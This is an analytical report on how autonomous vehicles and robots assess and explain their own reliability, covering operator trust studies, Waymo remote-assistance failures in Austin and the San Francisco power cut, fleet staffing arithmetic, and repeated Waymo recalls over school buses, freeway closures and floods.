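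These two failures call for different safeguards. With the damaged motors, the list of broken assumptions was right but the percentage was wrong, so an operator should see both. With the blocks, the list was incomplete, and only the lack of progress revealed the problem. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) proposes a second estimate of whether the first one is correct, based partly on how far the situation is from the training data. This second estimate could replace a confident prediction with a warning that the prediction is unreliable for the robot driving in circles.

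Assumptions are easier to list than events because they come from software that the designers wrote. But the list can still have gaps, and Cao and colleagues concede that finding every assumption may be infeasible. On Ingenuity's sixth flight, for example, a checker could have caught the wrong timestamps on the pictures only if an engineer had written down that the timestamps must be correct. Self-assessment also takes considerable work. In the maze study, it required more than 2,700 lines of code, compared with about 1,100 for the robot's behaviour. However, the checkers for the sensors alone predicted success nearly as well as the full set, at least for the kinds of damage the researchers tried.

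### Do operators make better decisions with such reports?

Conlon and colleagues tested outcome assessment on 155 people recruited online. Each participant guided a simulated robot across a map that showed only the area around the robot, and could steer it or let it drive itself. Some robots gave calculated reports of their confidence and others gave random ones. Everyone also did some tasks without any report.

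People who saw calculated reports had significantly fewer failures than people who saw none, and the effect was moderate. They also abandoned more tasks, so they may have avoided some failures by abandoning tasks that would have failed. That was reasonable under the study's payment scheme, which deducted five points for a failure and three for an abandoned task. Their trust in the robot rose slightly, but the rise could have been chance.

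The participants tended to take over when the stated confidence was low and leave the robot alone when it was high, even if the report was random. This is worrying for unforeseen events. The calculated reports came from simulations that contained all the actual craters and debris. If a drone's simulator lacks cranes, its operator will probably believe a "very good" label as readily as these participants believed random reports.

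In other experiments, people see the reasons behind a recommendation. *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) reports an early one, in which people directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles while software recommended a plan and a back-up. The recommended plan was wrong in three of every eight missions. The display had three levels of detail, and the highest showed the software's reasoning and uncertainty. As the detail increased, people performed better and trusted the software more, and their workload and response times didn't rise.

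Showing uncertainty had mixed effects in related studies. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, found that it didn't raise trust any further. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), people seemed to find the display less usable when it showed uncertainty, but they performed better. A company that chooses a display based on what operators like could therefore pick one that they perform worse with.

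Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested the software's reasons and its stated confidence separately. Each of 131 students completed 200 missions, choosing between two unmanned vehicles each time. Software recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, the display also showed how the software had scored each vehicle, including which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. About half the students also saw the software's confidence, labeled "somewhat" or "highly" confident, which they had learned meant 60% and 90%.

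The students who saw no confidence labels gave these results:

| | Less detail | More detail |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 85% | 91% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 72% | 73% |

The students' overall accuracy, weighted by how often the advice was right, rose from about 82% to 86.5%. But the same students had already chosen correctly 84% of the time in practice missions with no advice. The comparison is rough, because the practice missions may have been easier or harder, but it suggests that the recommendations were of little use until the students could see the reasons for them.

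The confidence labels were accurate but made no overall difference. When the software was highly confident, students accepted right advice more often (91% against 87%) but rejected wrong advice less often (64% against 74%). The labels affected how readily students agreed with the advice but didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

This may be partly because the labels contained little information. Even "somewhat confident" advice was right more often than wrong, so a student who relied on the label alone should have accepted every recommendation. The labels' Brier score works out at 0.165 (lower is better), against 0.188 for software that states 75% every time. A vehicle that could identify the missions on which it had a 20% chance of success would give its operator a much better reason to change the plan.

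Tatasciore and colleagues also cite an older study by McGuirl and Sarter in which confidence reports did help. Pilots who received them while dealing with icing were less likely to follow bad advice than pilots who knew only the system's overall reliability. But many pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was right.

### Explanations in words

*Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2024) turns the checkers' results into sentences. At one point, a simulated block-arranging robot reports that it has about a 5% chance of success, lists the broken assumptions, and adds that the chance would be 75% if the blocks could be gripped, which is one of those assumptions. On 19 test runs, the predictions had an area under the curve of 0.916, and the stated chances were off by 8.6 percentage points on average.

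The last part of the explanation could be the most useful because it suggests what to fix. However, the software gets the 75% by changing one checker's result and leaving the rest alone. In the maze study, camera noise often caused the software to flag the wheels as malfunctioning too. An operator who read that success depended on the wheels might send a technician to repair them when the actual problem was a dirty lens.

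The researchers wrote these sentences as fixed templates and judged the results themselves, without a user study. They suggest replacing the templates with language models, since few operators will know what a label such as "scatter_reachable" means. The ferry prototype in *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) already used a model that describes camera images in words, but its small trial couldn't show whether the explanations improved decisions.

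A template can print only what the checkers found, but a language model can also give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the vehicle's behaviour. If a drone turns back because a battery cell is failing and the model writes that wind was the cause, the operator might wait for the wind to drop and relaunch the drone with the cell still failing.

Tatasciore and colleagues' results partly support the objection that a fluent explanation may raise trust without making anyone more accurate. More detail raised both trust and overall accuracy, but the accuracy gain came entirely from accepting right advice. The students were no better at rejecting wrong advice, even though the fuller display often contained the evidence against it, such as a missing symbol for rain. In an earlier study by Bhaskara and colleagues, which Tatasciore and colleagues cite, more detail made people worse at distinguishing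 right advice from wrong.

People may need a reason to doubt the software before they read its explanation closely. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff and colleagues told participants beforehand how reliable the advice would be. According to Tatasciore and colleagues' summary, more detailed explanations helped people reject wrong advice when they knew the software was less reliable, but not when they knew it was highly reliable. This is a problem for reliable vehicles, because operators are least likely to check their rare mistakes.

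*Adaptable Automation Transparency*, a more recent project that began with 73 students and 150 missions, examines whether operators should choose how much detail to see. Choosing could save time on routine missions, but an operator who already trusts a wrong recommendation has little reason to open the explanation that would show the error.

A test of a vehicle that explains itself in fluent sentences could use random reports, as Conlon and colleagues did. Some operators would see the real explanation, and others would see an equally fluent one from a different mission. If both groups trust the vehicle equally and predict its next action equally well, the explanation's content isn't helping them.

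## What changes when the vehicle asks a person for help?

A vehicle that can detect when it is likely to fail can ask a remote assistance agent for help beforehand, as Waymo's robotaxis do. The result then depends on both the software's judgement and the agent's, and either can be wrong.

### From doubt to action

In letters to US Senator Edward Markey, Aurora (2026) and six other companies described much the same sequence. The vehicle's software detects that it is unsure and sends a request to a human agent, who looks at what the sensors show and answers. The software then decides whether and how to act on the answer.

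A vehicle can fail to request help when it needs it if its software doesn't detect its own uncertainty. In the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian, there was no uncertainty to prompt a request, because the software had reached a definite but wrong conclusion about what the car had hit. Vehicles can also request help too often. Waymo says its cars sometimes do so even when they could confidently proceed, and that they resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers.

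The form of the question limits what the agent can contribute. A Motional car stops and sends a proposed plan, which the agent can approve or replace. A yes-or-no question is quicker to answer, but the answer can leave out a hazard. If a car asks whether its lane is clear, "yes" doesn't warn it about a power line hanging over the junction beyond.

A Waymo agent who takes a request has also probably seen nothing of what led up to it, because agents return to a general pool after each answer. Waymo scores them on correctness and handling time, and scoring handling time could discourage them from studying the scene for longer.

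The scene may change before the vehicle acts on a person's advice. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. All seven companies said their software would ignore dangerous advice, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. That safeguard should work well when the sensors clearly show a cyclist, but it is much weaker when the software has asked about something it couldn't determine itself, because it then has little basis for rejecting the answer.

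### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo robotaxi coming the other way stopped for it, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

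When a robotaxi asked for help near a school bus, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The robotaxi drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Four other cars had already passed the bus. Nobody crashed. The NTSB calls this account preliminary and hasn't determined the probable cause. A month earlier, Waymo had announced a recall over similar incidents.

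The three tests give different results before and after the agent's answer. The robotaxi acted appropriately when it stopped and when it stayed put while unsure. Driving on was inappropriate, because Texas law requires drivers to remain stopped and children were boarding. Judged by outcome alone, the vehicle coped. It also did what the agent presumably expected after she mistakenly answered "No", but a manager who believed that the software rejects unsafe advice would have been surprised.

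An evaluator should record separately whether the software was right to be unsure, whether its question covered what mattered, whether the answer was correct, and whether the action made sense given both the answer and the sensor readings. A single score for the vehicle would not show which of these went wrong. In Austin the answer was plainly wrong, but the question was also poor, because "No" could mean either that the other vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off.

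Whether the software should have acted on the answer depends on its confidence beforehand, which the NTSB hasn't published. In an invented example, software stops 1,000 times for what looks like a loading bus, the signals are active in 900 of those cases, and agents answer correctly 98% of the time.

| | Agent says "Yes" | Agent says "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Signals active | 882 | 18 |
| Signals off | 2 | 98 |

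Of the 116 "No" answers, 18 (about 16%) are wrong, so software that drives on at every "No" will pass 18 loading buses, even though the agents are very accurate. A wrong "Yes" only causes a short wait, so it would be reasonable to require a second agent to confirm each "No". If the two agents made mistakes independently, both would wrongly say "No" less than once in the 1,000 stops. But their mistakes might not be independent if both saw the same poor picture.

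The Austin agent's mistake seems unlikely to have come from lacking a US driving licence or from outdated information sent over a slow connection, both of which Markey's office asks about. About half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines and hold local licences, but this one was in Michigan. The typical one-way delay to Waymo's US centres is about 150 milliseconds, and the stop arms were still out when the car moved off. It is more plausible that the agent had a poor view, looked too hastily or misread the question, but that is a guess.

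Marron and colleagues suggest that a car might sometimes copy the traffic around it when it is unsure, but that wouldn't have helped in Austin either, because the other drivers were breaking the law.

### Who is responsible for the answer?

The companies place responsibility for driving with the software. Nuro calls its system the only driver and operator of the vehicle in driverless mode, and Motional says its system keeps full responsibility for carrying out each manoeuvre safely. The software does steer the vehicle, but it can't compensate an injured person, so in practice people or companies have to be responsible. The company that deploys the software also employs the agents or hires them through a contractor, and it writes the questions they answer. It makes sense to hold that company responsible for the combined result, and to separate the agent's error from the software's mainly to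 fix them.

The Austin case therefore supports Koopman's view that we should examine the car and its assistants together, whether or not we call the assistants remote drivers.

The way companies divide responsibility can also keep failures out of the record. Markey asked for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Aurora replied that its specialists only give advice and don't operate the trucks. That doesn't answer the question, because an agent who can't steer can still cause a violation by giving the software false information. May Mobility said that its agents can't override the vehicle, and referred him to public crash reports. Motional said it had no such cases. Waymo withheld its answer as confidential, five weeks after the Austin incident.

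When an agent makes a mistake, Waymo immediately withdraws their certification and retrains them, while May Mobility counsels them individually and dismisses them if the problem persists or is severe enough. These measures may make agents more careful, but a confusing question will keep confusing agents until someone rewrites it.

Tesla, by contrast, lets its staff drive a car directly as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. The person is then the driver, so a delay in the video matters much more than when the software is steering.

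### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the software sometimes asked a human agent for confirmation first, a precaution dating from the company's early deployment. The power cut led to so many requests that a backlog formed, and some cars waited at junctions for answers.

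In a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for help began to far exceed their usual volume. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point. They had 1,593 stoppages, which the commission defines as stops of two minutes or more when a car can't proceed without outside help. That averages nearly two per car, but nobody has published how many different cars stalled. The SFCTA, the county transportation authority, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently counting each stoppage as a separate vehicle.

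More than 96% of the stoppages ended when the car drove on by itself. Staff or first responders had to retrieve the other cars. Waymo counts 62 retrievals, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, and the SFCTA counts at least 63.

The filing doesn't give the number of stoppages caused by unanswered requests. Waymo warns that the total includes cars held up by ordinary congestion and other drivers' erratic behaviour, and that a car may have received help it didn't need. So 1,593 is probably higher than the number of cars that were waiting for confirmation, though Waymo's own account leaves little doubt that the backlog of requests contributed to the congestion.

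Some of the stops delayed other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stalled Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. A disabled Waymo car also delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

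The request backlog can't explain all of this. At 2:20 p.m., more than two hours before the surge in requests, firefighters reached the burning substation and had to move a Waymo car out of the way. The SFMTA says it is hard to separate the effects of stranded cars from those of the power cut.

Emergency dispatchers reporting blocked roads had to compete for Waymo's attention with the vehicles they were calling about. They made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders, which took two hours and 36 minutes in total. One person was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

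Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was a failure of operational management, and apparently not of the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble. The distinction is useful, but making the cars wait for confirmation was a design decision. Waiting at a dark junction is cautious and predictable for a single car, so an evaluator who judges cars one at a time may approve a response that isn't safe when the whole fleet does it.

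### How many people does a fleet need?

An older estimate of how many vehicles one person can look after is called fan-out. The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich published a version of it in 2003:

FO = NT / IT + 1

Here NT is neglect time, how long a vehicle can run before it needs attention (called neglect tolerance in earlier measures), and IT is interaction time, how long the person spends on the vehicle.

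In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each vehicle sends one request for help an hour, and an agent takes 30 seconds to answer it. If the vehicle waits for the answer, its neglect time is the other 3,570 seconds of the hour. During a power cut, each vehicle sends ten requests an hour.

| | Ordinary hour | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per vehicle | 1 | 10 |
| Neglect time | 3,570 seconds | 330 seconds |
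| Fan-out | 120 vehicles | 12 vehicles |
| People kept busy | About 8 | About 83 |

In an ordinary hour, 1,000 requests of 30 seconds each add up to enough work for 8.3 people. The company needs a few more than that because requests arrive unevenly. By a standard queueing formula, a vehicle would wait about 34 seconds on average with nine people on duty, but under two seconds with 12.

Twelve people seem like more than enough if vehicles need help independently of one another. One car meets a fallen branch while another meets a badly parked van, and across a large fleet such requests average out. The number of people needed at once would then rarely exceed about 17, and would almost never reach 83 by chance.

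A power cut removes that independence because it gives every vehicle in the area the same problem at the same time. The fan-out formula still works with the new neglect time, but a planner who uses the neglect time measured on ordinary days will get 120 when the true figure is 12.

The 12 people can answer 24 requests a minute. If every vehicle waits until someone answers, about 500 will be waiting after five minutes. Eventually about 860 of the 1,000 vehicles will be waiting at any moment, and each wait will last about 36 minutes. Mary Cummings and colleagues later added waiting time to the fan-out formula. This helps planners see such delays, but they still have to consider the event that causes them.

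Better software can make the fleet more vulnerable to a surge in requests for help. Suppose an update halves the ordinary requests and the company halves its staff. If a power cut still produces ten requests per vehicle an hour, each remaining staff member will face twice as many as before. Waymo says it uses request rates by city and time of day to ensure adequate staffing, and expects staffing to change as requests per mile fall. That is sensible for ordinary days, but the company needs to calculate its emergency staffing separately.

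Keeping 83 people ready for a rare evening would be expensive. Giving one answer to many vehicles would be cheaper, since their requests are all the same. Waymo says it can now mark a region as blacked out so that its cars request help less often, and that an alert warns staff of a sudden rise in requests about dead signals. A single answer wouldn't work for every vehicle after an earthquake, though, when one street might have rubble in it and the next a gas leak.

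### What the companies disclosed

The companies told Markey rather little about whether they could handle such a surge. All seven refused to say how often their vehicles receive help, as the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports. Most of them disclosed only how long a signal takes to travel one way:

| Company | Remote staff | One-way signal delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 70 on duty for over 3,000 vehicles | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
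| May Mobility | "A relatively small number" | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | No number given | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | No number given | 200 ms |
| Zoox | No number given | At worst 333 ms |
| Aurora | No number given | Not given |
| Tesla | No number given | Not given |

Signal delay matters if a person is steering, but half a second is trivial compared with a long wait for an agent. Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. An average over weeks of ordinary operation can stay at a few seconds even if hundreds of cars wait many minutes one evening.

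If each answer took 30 seconds, a figure invented for illustration, Waymo's 70 agents could answer 140 requests a minute. If all 829 cars in the San Francisco outage had each asked once at the same time, answering them would have taken about six minutes, assuming all the agents were qualified for the task and ignored every other city. By then, many of the first cars would have reached another dark signal. The figure of 70 is from February, so staffing may have been different during the December outage. At a city hearing in March, Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote staff to vehicles or say when it would have more capacity, according to the SFCTA.

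What the vehicle does when nobody answers is at least as important as the staffing. Aurora says its trucks would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox says its cars can pull over without a connection. It also says it monitors how busy its agents are and may put fewer robotaxis into service when necessary. Running fewer cars limits new requests, but the cars already on the road still have to get through the next junction or find somewhere to stop.

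San Francisco wants regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, and to test those plans with city agencies in tabletop exercises and, on request, on the road. Waymo told the commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue to address in the current rulemaking. The city has the better argument, because a company can't learn from ordinary traffic how its staff will cope with ten times the usual number of requests. It could find out fairly cheaply by sending agents simulated requests at that rate and recording both the longest and the average wait.

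## Do repairs after one failure hold when the situation returns?

Waymo changed its software and its staff alerts after the San Francisco power cut, but nobody will know how well the changes work until there is another one. The situations that led to some of its other repairs have already returned. The company filed five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026, and in three cases its cars had the same kind of problem again after the first repair.

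Robotaxi recalls rarely require bringing the cars into a garage. Waymo owns its cars and can update their software remotely, but it must still tell NHTSA what went wrong, how many cars the problem affects and what it has changed. Anyone can then compare the stated repair with how the cars behaved afterward.

### School buses

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the first investigation began on 17 October 2025, after media reports. Waymo explained the problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the manufacturer fills in. Its software is designed to avoid blocking certain vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove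 on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

Waymo changed the software to prioritize staying stopped for the bus over moving out of its way. The update reached all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and the recall of 3,067 vehicles followed on 10 December. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The school district in Austin had counted 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving while students were getting on and off buses. An NHTSA official emailed Waymo on 24 November to ask whether it would (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Axios reported that Waymo declined because it believed its fixes were sufficient (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The Robot Report noted that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo had told the district about the updates. Some of those five may have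 involved cars still waiting for the new software.

That can't explain what happened in January, because the update had been complete for eight weeks by the 12th. That day, a robotaxi in Austin drove past a loading bus after a remote agent wrongly answered "No". The NTSB is also looking at an incident two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier repair was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the repair, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The agency also wants to find out what caused the later incidents. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

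The repair could have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the update, and the cars have since driven for almost a year. Suppose there were 10 incidents in those two months and 15 in the next six. Then 60% would have come after the repair, although the monthly rate had halved. Outsiders can't do this calculation with the real figures because the total is marked confidential in NHTSA's document, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the document.

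Waymo's reply has a similar weakness, because citations count only the violations that somebody noticed and ticketed. The first known incident in the recall, on 22 September 2025, led to no citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when school buses make far fewer stops. A better measure would be how many stopped buses the cars met and how many they passed.

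According to the preliminary account of the January incident, the car drove on because it sent a question and received a wrong answer, not because its software determined that it was blocking the bus. The two failures look the same to the children getting on, but the November update addressed only the second. It could have worked exactly as Waymo described and still made no difference in January.

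### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. The cars' trouble with closed lanes came in three rounds:

| When | What happened | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April 2026 | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had better information on closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | Stopped freeway service, then updated the software |
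| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven closed-lane incidents | Stopped freeway service again |

The first two rounds come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles. Waymo said there that the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or wrongly gave priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS News that during a ride in May his car came to construction signs and lights, with police in the distance, and sped up.

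The updated software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, weigh them more heavily against other hazards, and slow down when the car might be in one. Waymo also made its remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered a zone. It began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The later recall lists incidents only from 1 October, so the repair may have seemed to hold for about 14 weeks. A gap that long is weak evidence that the repair worked. The June filing describes three days with incidents in the first six months of freeway service, or one every two months. If such days came at random at that rate, a 14-week gap would occur about one time in five even without a repair. This estimate is rough, because Waymo mentions other events that it doesn't describe, and its cars were off the freeways for part of the time.

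On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes the two incidents that the department cited. In one, three robotaxis entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a robotaxi on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were making a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the car went briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

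The wording of the June repair may help explain the second incident. Waymo had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone", but a traffic break can happen anywhere on a freeway. If the car on Interstate 280 didn't detect construction, that part of the repair wouldn't have applied, even though the officers wanted the same response as they would have in a construction zone.

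Waymo then stopped freeway service nationwide, and on 19 November it filed two more recalls. One covers closed freeway lanes, a broader category than June's construction zones, and Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of the month. The other covers officers who direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that this recall followed a collision in which a robotaxi obeyed an officer's signal until something temporarily hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall on 6 November. Each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

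Incidents also tend to come in groups. Five of the Phoenix events happened on one day, seven cars entered the Bay Area closure on another, and the November filing includes three incidents on the 9th. Human drivers make different mistakes, but every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so if one robotaxi mishandles a closure, the next probably will too. The second Amazon drone hit the crane in Tolleson for a similar reason. A company could limit these repeats by closing a stretch of road to the whole fleet as soon as one car makes a mistake there. An evaluator could then count how many more cars make the same mistake there.

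### Flooded roads and drone boats

The June freeway repair drew on all three of ISO 21448's remedies: modifying the system, restricting it and handing authority to a person. Waymo began its repair for flooded roads with a restriction.

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo used its maps and weather controls to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA told Waymo that it still had to describe a full remedy in an amended report.

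A restriction works even if nobody understands why the software drove into the water, but it depends on predicting where the floods will be. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, so the April limits don't seem to have been enough.

On the flooded road, with the school buses and with the hidden officer, the car detected what mattered and began to respond correctly, by slowing or stopping, then carried on too soon. The software needed a rule about when it may stop being cautious, for instance that an officer's order to stop remains in force while a truck blocks the car's view of the officer. Better cameras wouldn't have fixed any of these failures. Waymo has dealt with the three as separate defects. That may be right, because the code behind them could be quite different, but a tester would want to know whether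 the same error occurs in other situations.

In US Navy tests in 2025, by contrast, different accidents had related causes. In August, Reuters reported that a drone boat had stalled during a test off California and another had run into its side, ridden over its deck and fallen back into the water. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, whose captain was thrown into the sea and rescued. Reuters' sources blamed both accidents on a mix of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers.

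A repair aimed only at stalling might not have kept the next boat from accelerating under tow. Engineers who grouped the accidents by cause would have looked first at the connection between the two sets of software. Outsiders can't check which approach the Navy took or whether it worked, because drone boats have no public recall filings.

### How a safe fleet can keep making the same mistake

Waymo answers criticism of these failures partly with its crash record. When it announced the school bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, a reduction of about 92%. Rivers cites a more recent company claim of 95% fewer serious crashes.

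Kusano and colleagues at Waymo explained the method behind such figures in a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million driverless miles. They compared the cars' crashes per mile with the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same cities. They adjusted the human rate for where Waymo's cars drive and for unreported injury crashes. The comparison covered only surface streets, so it doesn't measure how safe the cars are on freeways.

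The Los Angeles Times' own analysis of federal data, in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, gives some independent support for the trend. It found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. The number of accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles still tripled in a year, because the increase in cars outweighed the fall in the rate.

Vehicles can also have a low crash rate despite bad judgement in rare situations. In an invented example, robotaxis and human drivers each cover 100 million miles and come across 10,000 closed freeway lanes. One in 20 entries into a closed lane leads to an injury crash.

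| | Robotaxis | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes in ordinary driving | 80 | 400 |
| Closed lanes entered | 20 | 1 |
| Injury crashes in closed lanes | 1 | 0.05 |
| All injury crashes | 81 | About 400 |

The robotaxis have 80% fewer injury crashes even though they are 20 times as likely to enter a closed lane. If they entered ten times as many closed lanes, their total number of injury crashes would rise only to 90. The overall crash rate is therefore a very poor check on whether a repair to a rare problem has worked, although it is a good measure of how many people a fleet hurts.

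Both columns matter. A city that banned these robotaxis for entering closed lanes would have about 320 more injury crashes if human drivers covered the same distance. But the 20 entries mostly endanger road workers on foot, who gain little from safer driving elsewhere, and the company can prevent such entries without losing those safety gains. Waymo is doing this for now by keeping its cars off freeways, and it says it still provides more than half a million trips a week on surface streets.

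Waymo also points out that nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents. That is only partly reassuring, because after eleven entries without an injury, the true chance of an injury per entry could still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. This would be so even if the entries were independent, and three incidents on one day probably weren't.

Human drivers pass stopped school buses too, as four did in Austin on 12 January before the robotaxi arrived. Waymo's safety board considered human drivers' rates before deciding on the December recall. If robotaxis pass stopped buses less often than people do, replacing human drivers with them would make bus stops safer, but Waymo's filing doesn't include that comparison. The UN and Britain also use a competent and careful driver as their standard, and such a driver doesn't pass a loading bus at all.

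### Testing a repair on the whole class

Before each release, software engineers run regression tests, which repeat a set of old cases to check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. Waymo says the school bus problem first appeared with the August release, which would make it a regression. Replaying a few hundred ordinary school bus stops on that release might have exposed the problem before the release reached cars on the road.

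Replaying old incidents shows only that the software now handles those incidents. To find out whether a repair covers the class, testers need to define the class by what the vehicle must do, then vary everything else:

| Part of the test | Stopped school bus | Closed freeway lane |
|---|---|---|
| What the car must do | Stay stopped until the lights are off and the arm is in | Stay out of the lane, or slow down and leave it |
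| Past failures to replay | Clearing the way for the bus; a wrong answer from an agent | Missed ramp signs; a gap between cones; a police traffic break |
| Changes to the scene | A truck hides the arm; low sun | Some cones are missing; rain at night |
| Temptations | Other cars pass the bus | Debris in the open lane |
| Cases where it should carry on | A parked bus with its lights off | Cones on the shoulder only |

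Of these rows, an ordinary test is most likely to leave out the temptations. Waymo traced the failures in both the school bus and freeway recalls to software that put another goal first. A car can pass every test with an empty road and a clearly visible bus, then fail when one of its other goals favors moving.

Testers also have to combine the rows. Four positions of the bus, five levels of visibility, six temptations and five lengths of stop make 600 combinations, which a simulator can easily run. Varying one thing at a time would take only 17 runs, but it would miss a car that waits in good light and in low sun, but drives off in low sun when the car ahead does. The simulated stops should include wrong answers from remote agents at a realistic rate, because the agents help keep the car stopped.

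Without the last row, a car could pass by stopping for every bus and never moving again. It would block the street but still get a perfect score on the first four rows.

Testers should hide some of the cases from the developers who make the repair. Suppose they think of 20 cases that could trigger the failure, show the developers 12 and keep eight hidden. Before the repair, the car fails six of the hidden eight. Afterwards it passes all 12 that the developers saw but still fails five of the hidden ones, so the repair has done little beyond the cases they saw. Passing all eight would be much better evidence that the repair works in new situations, although eight is still a small sample.

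California's conditions for lifting its order partly provide a test of this kind. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, a much wider range than the two incidents it cited. In its public statement, it doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough. Waymo is continuing freeway tests with a specialist behind the wheel, so it can observe how the cars handle real closures while someone is there to take over. If its cars met 300 independent closures and the specialist never had to stop a car from entering, the true rate of entry could still be as high as 1%. A fleet that met 10,000 closures a year might then enter 100 of them.
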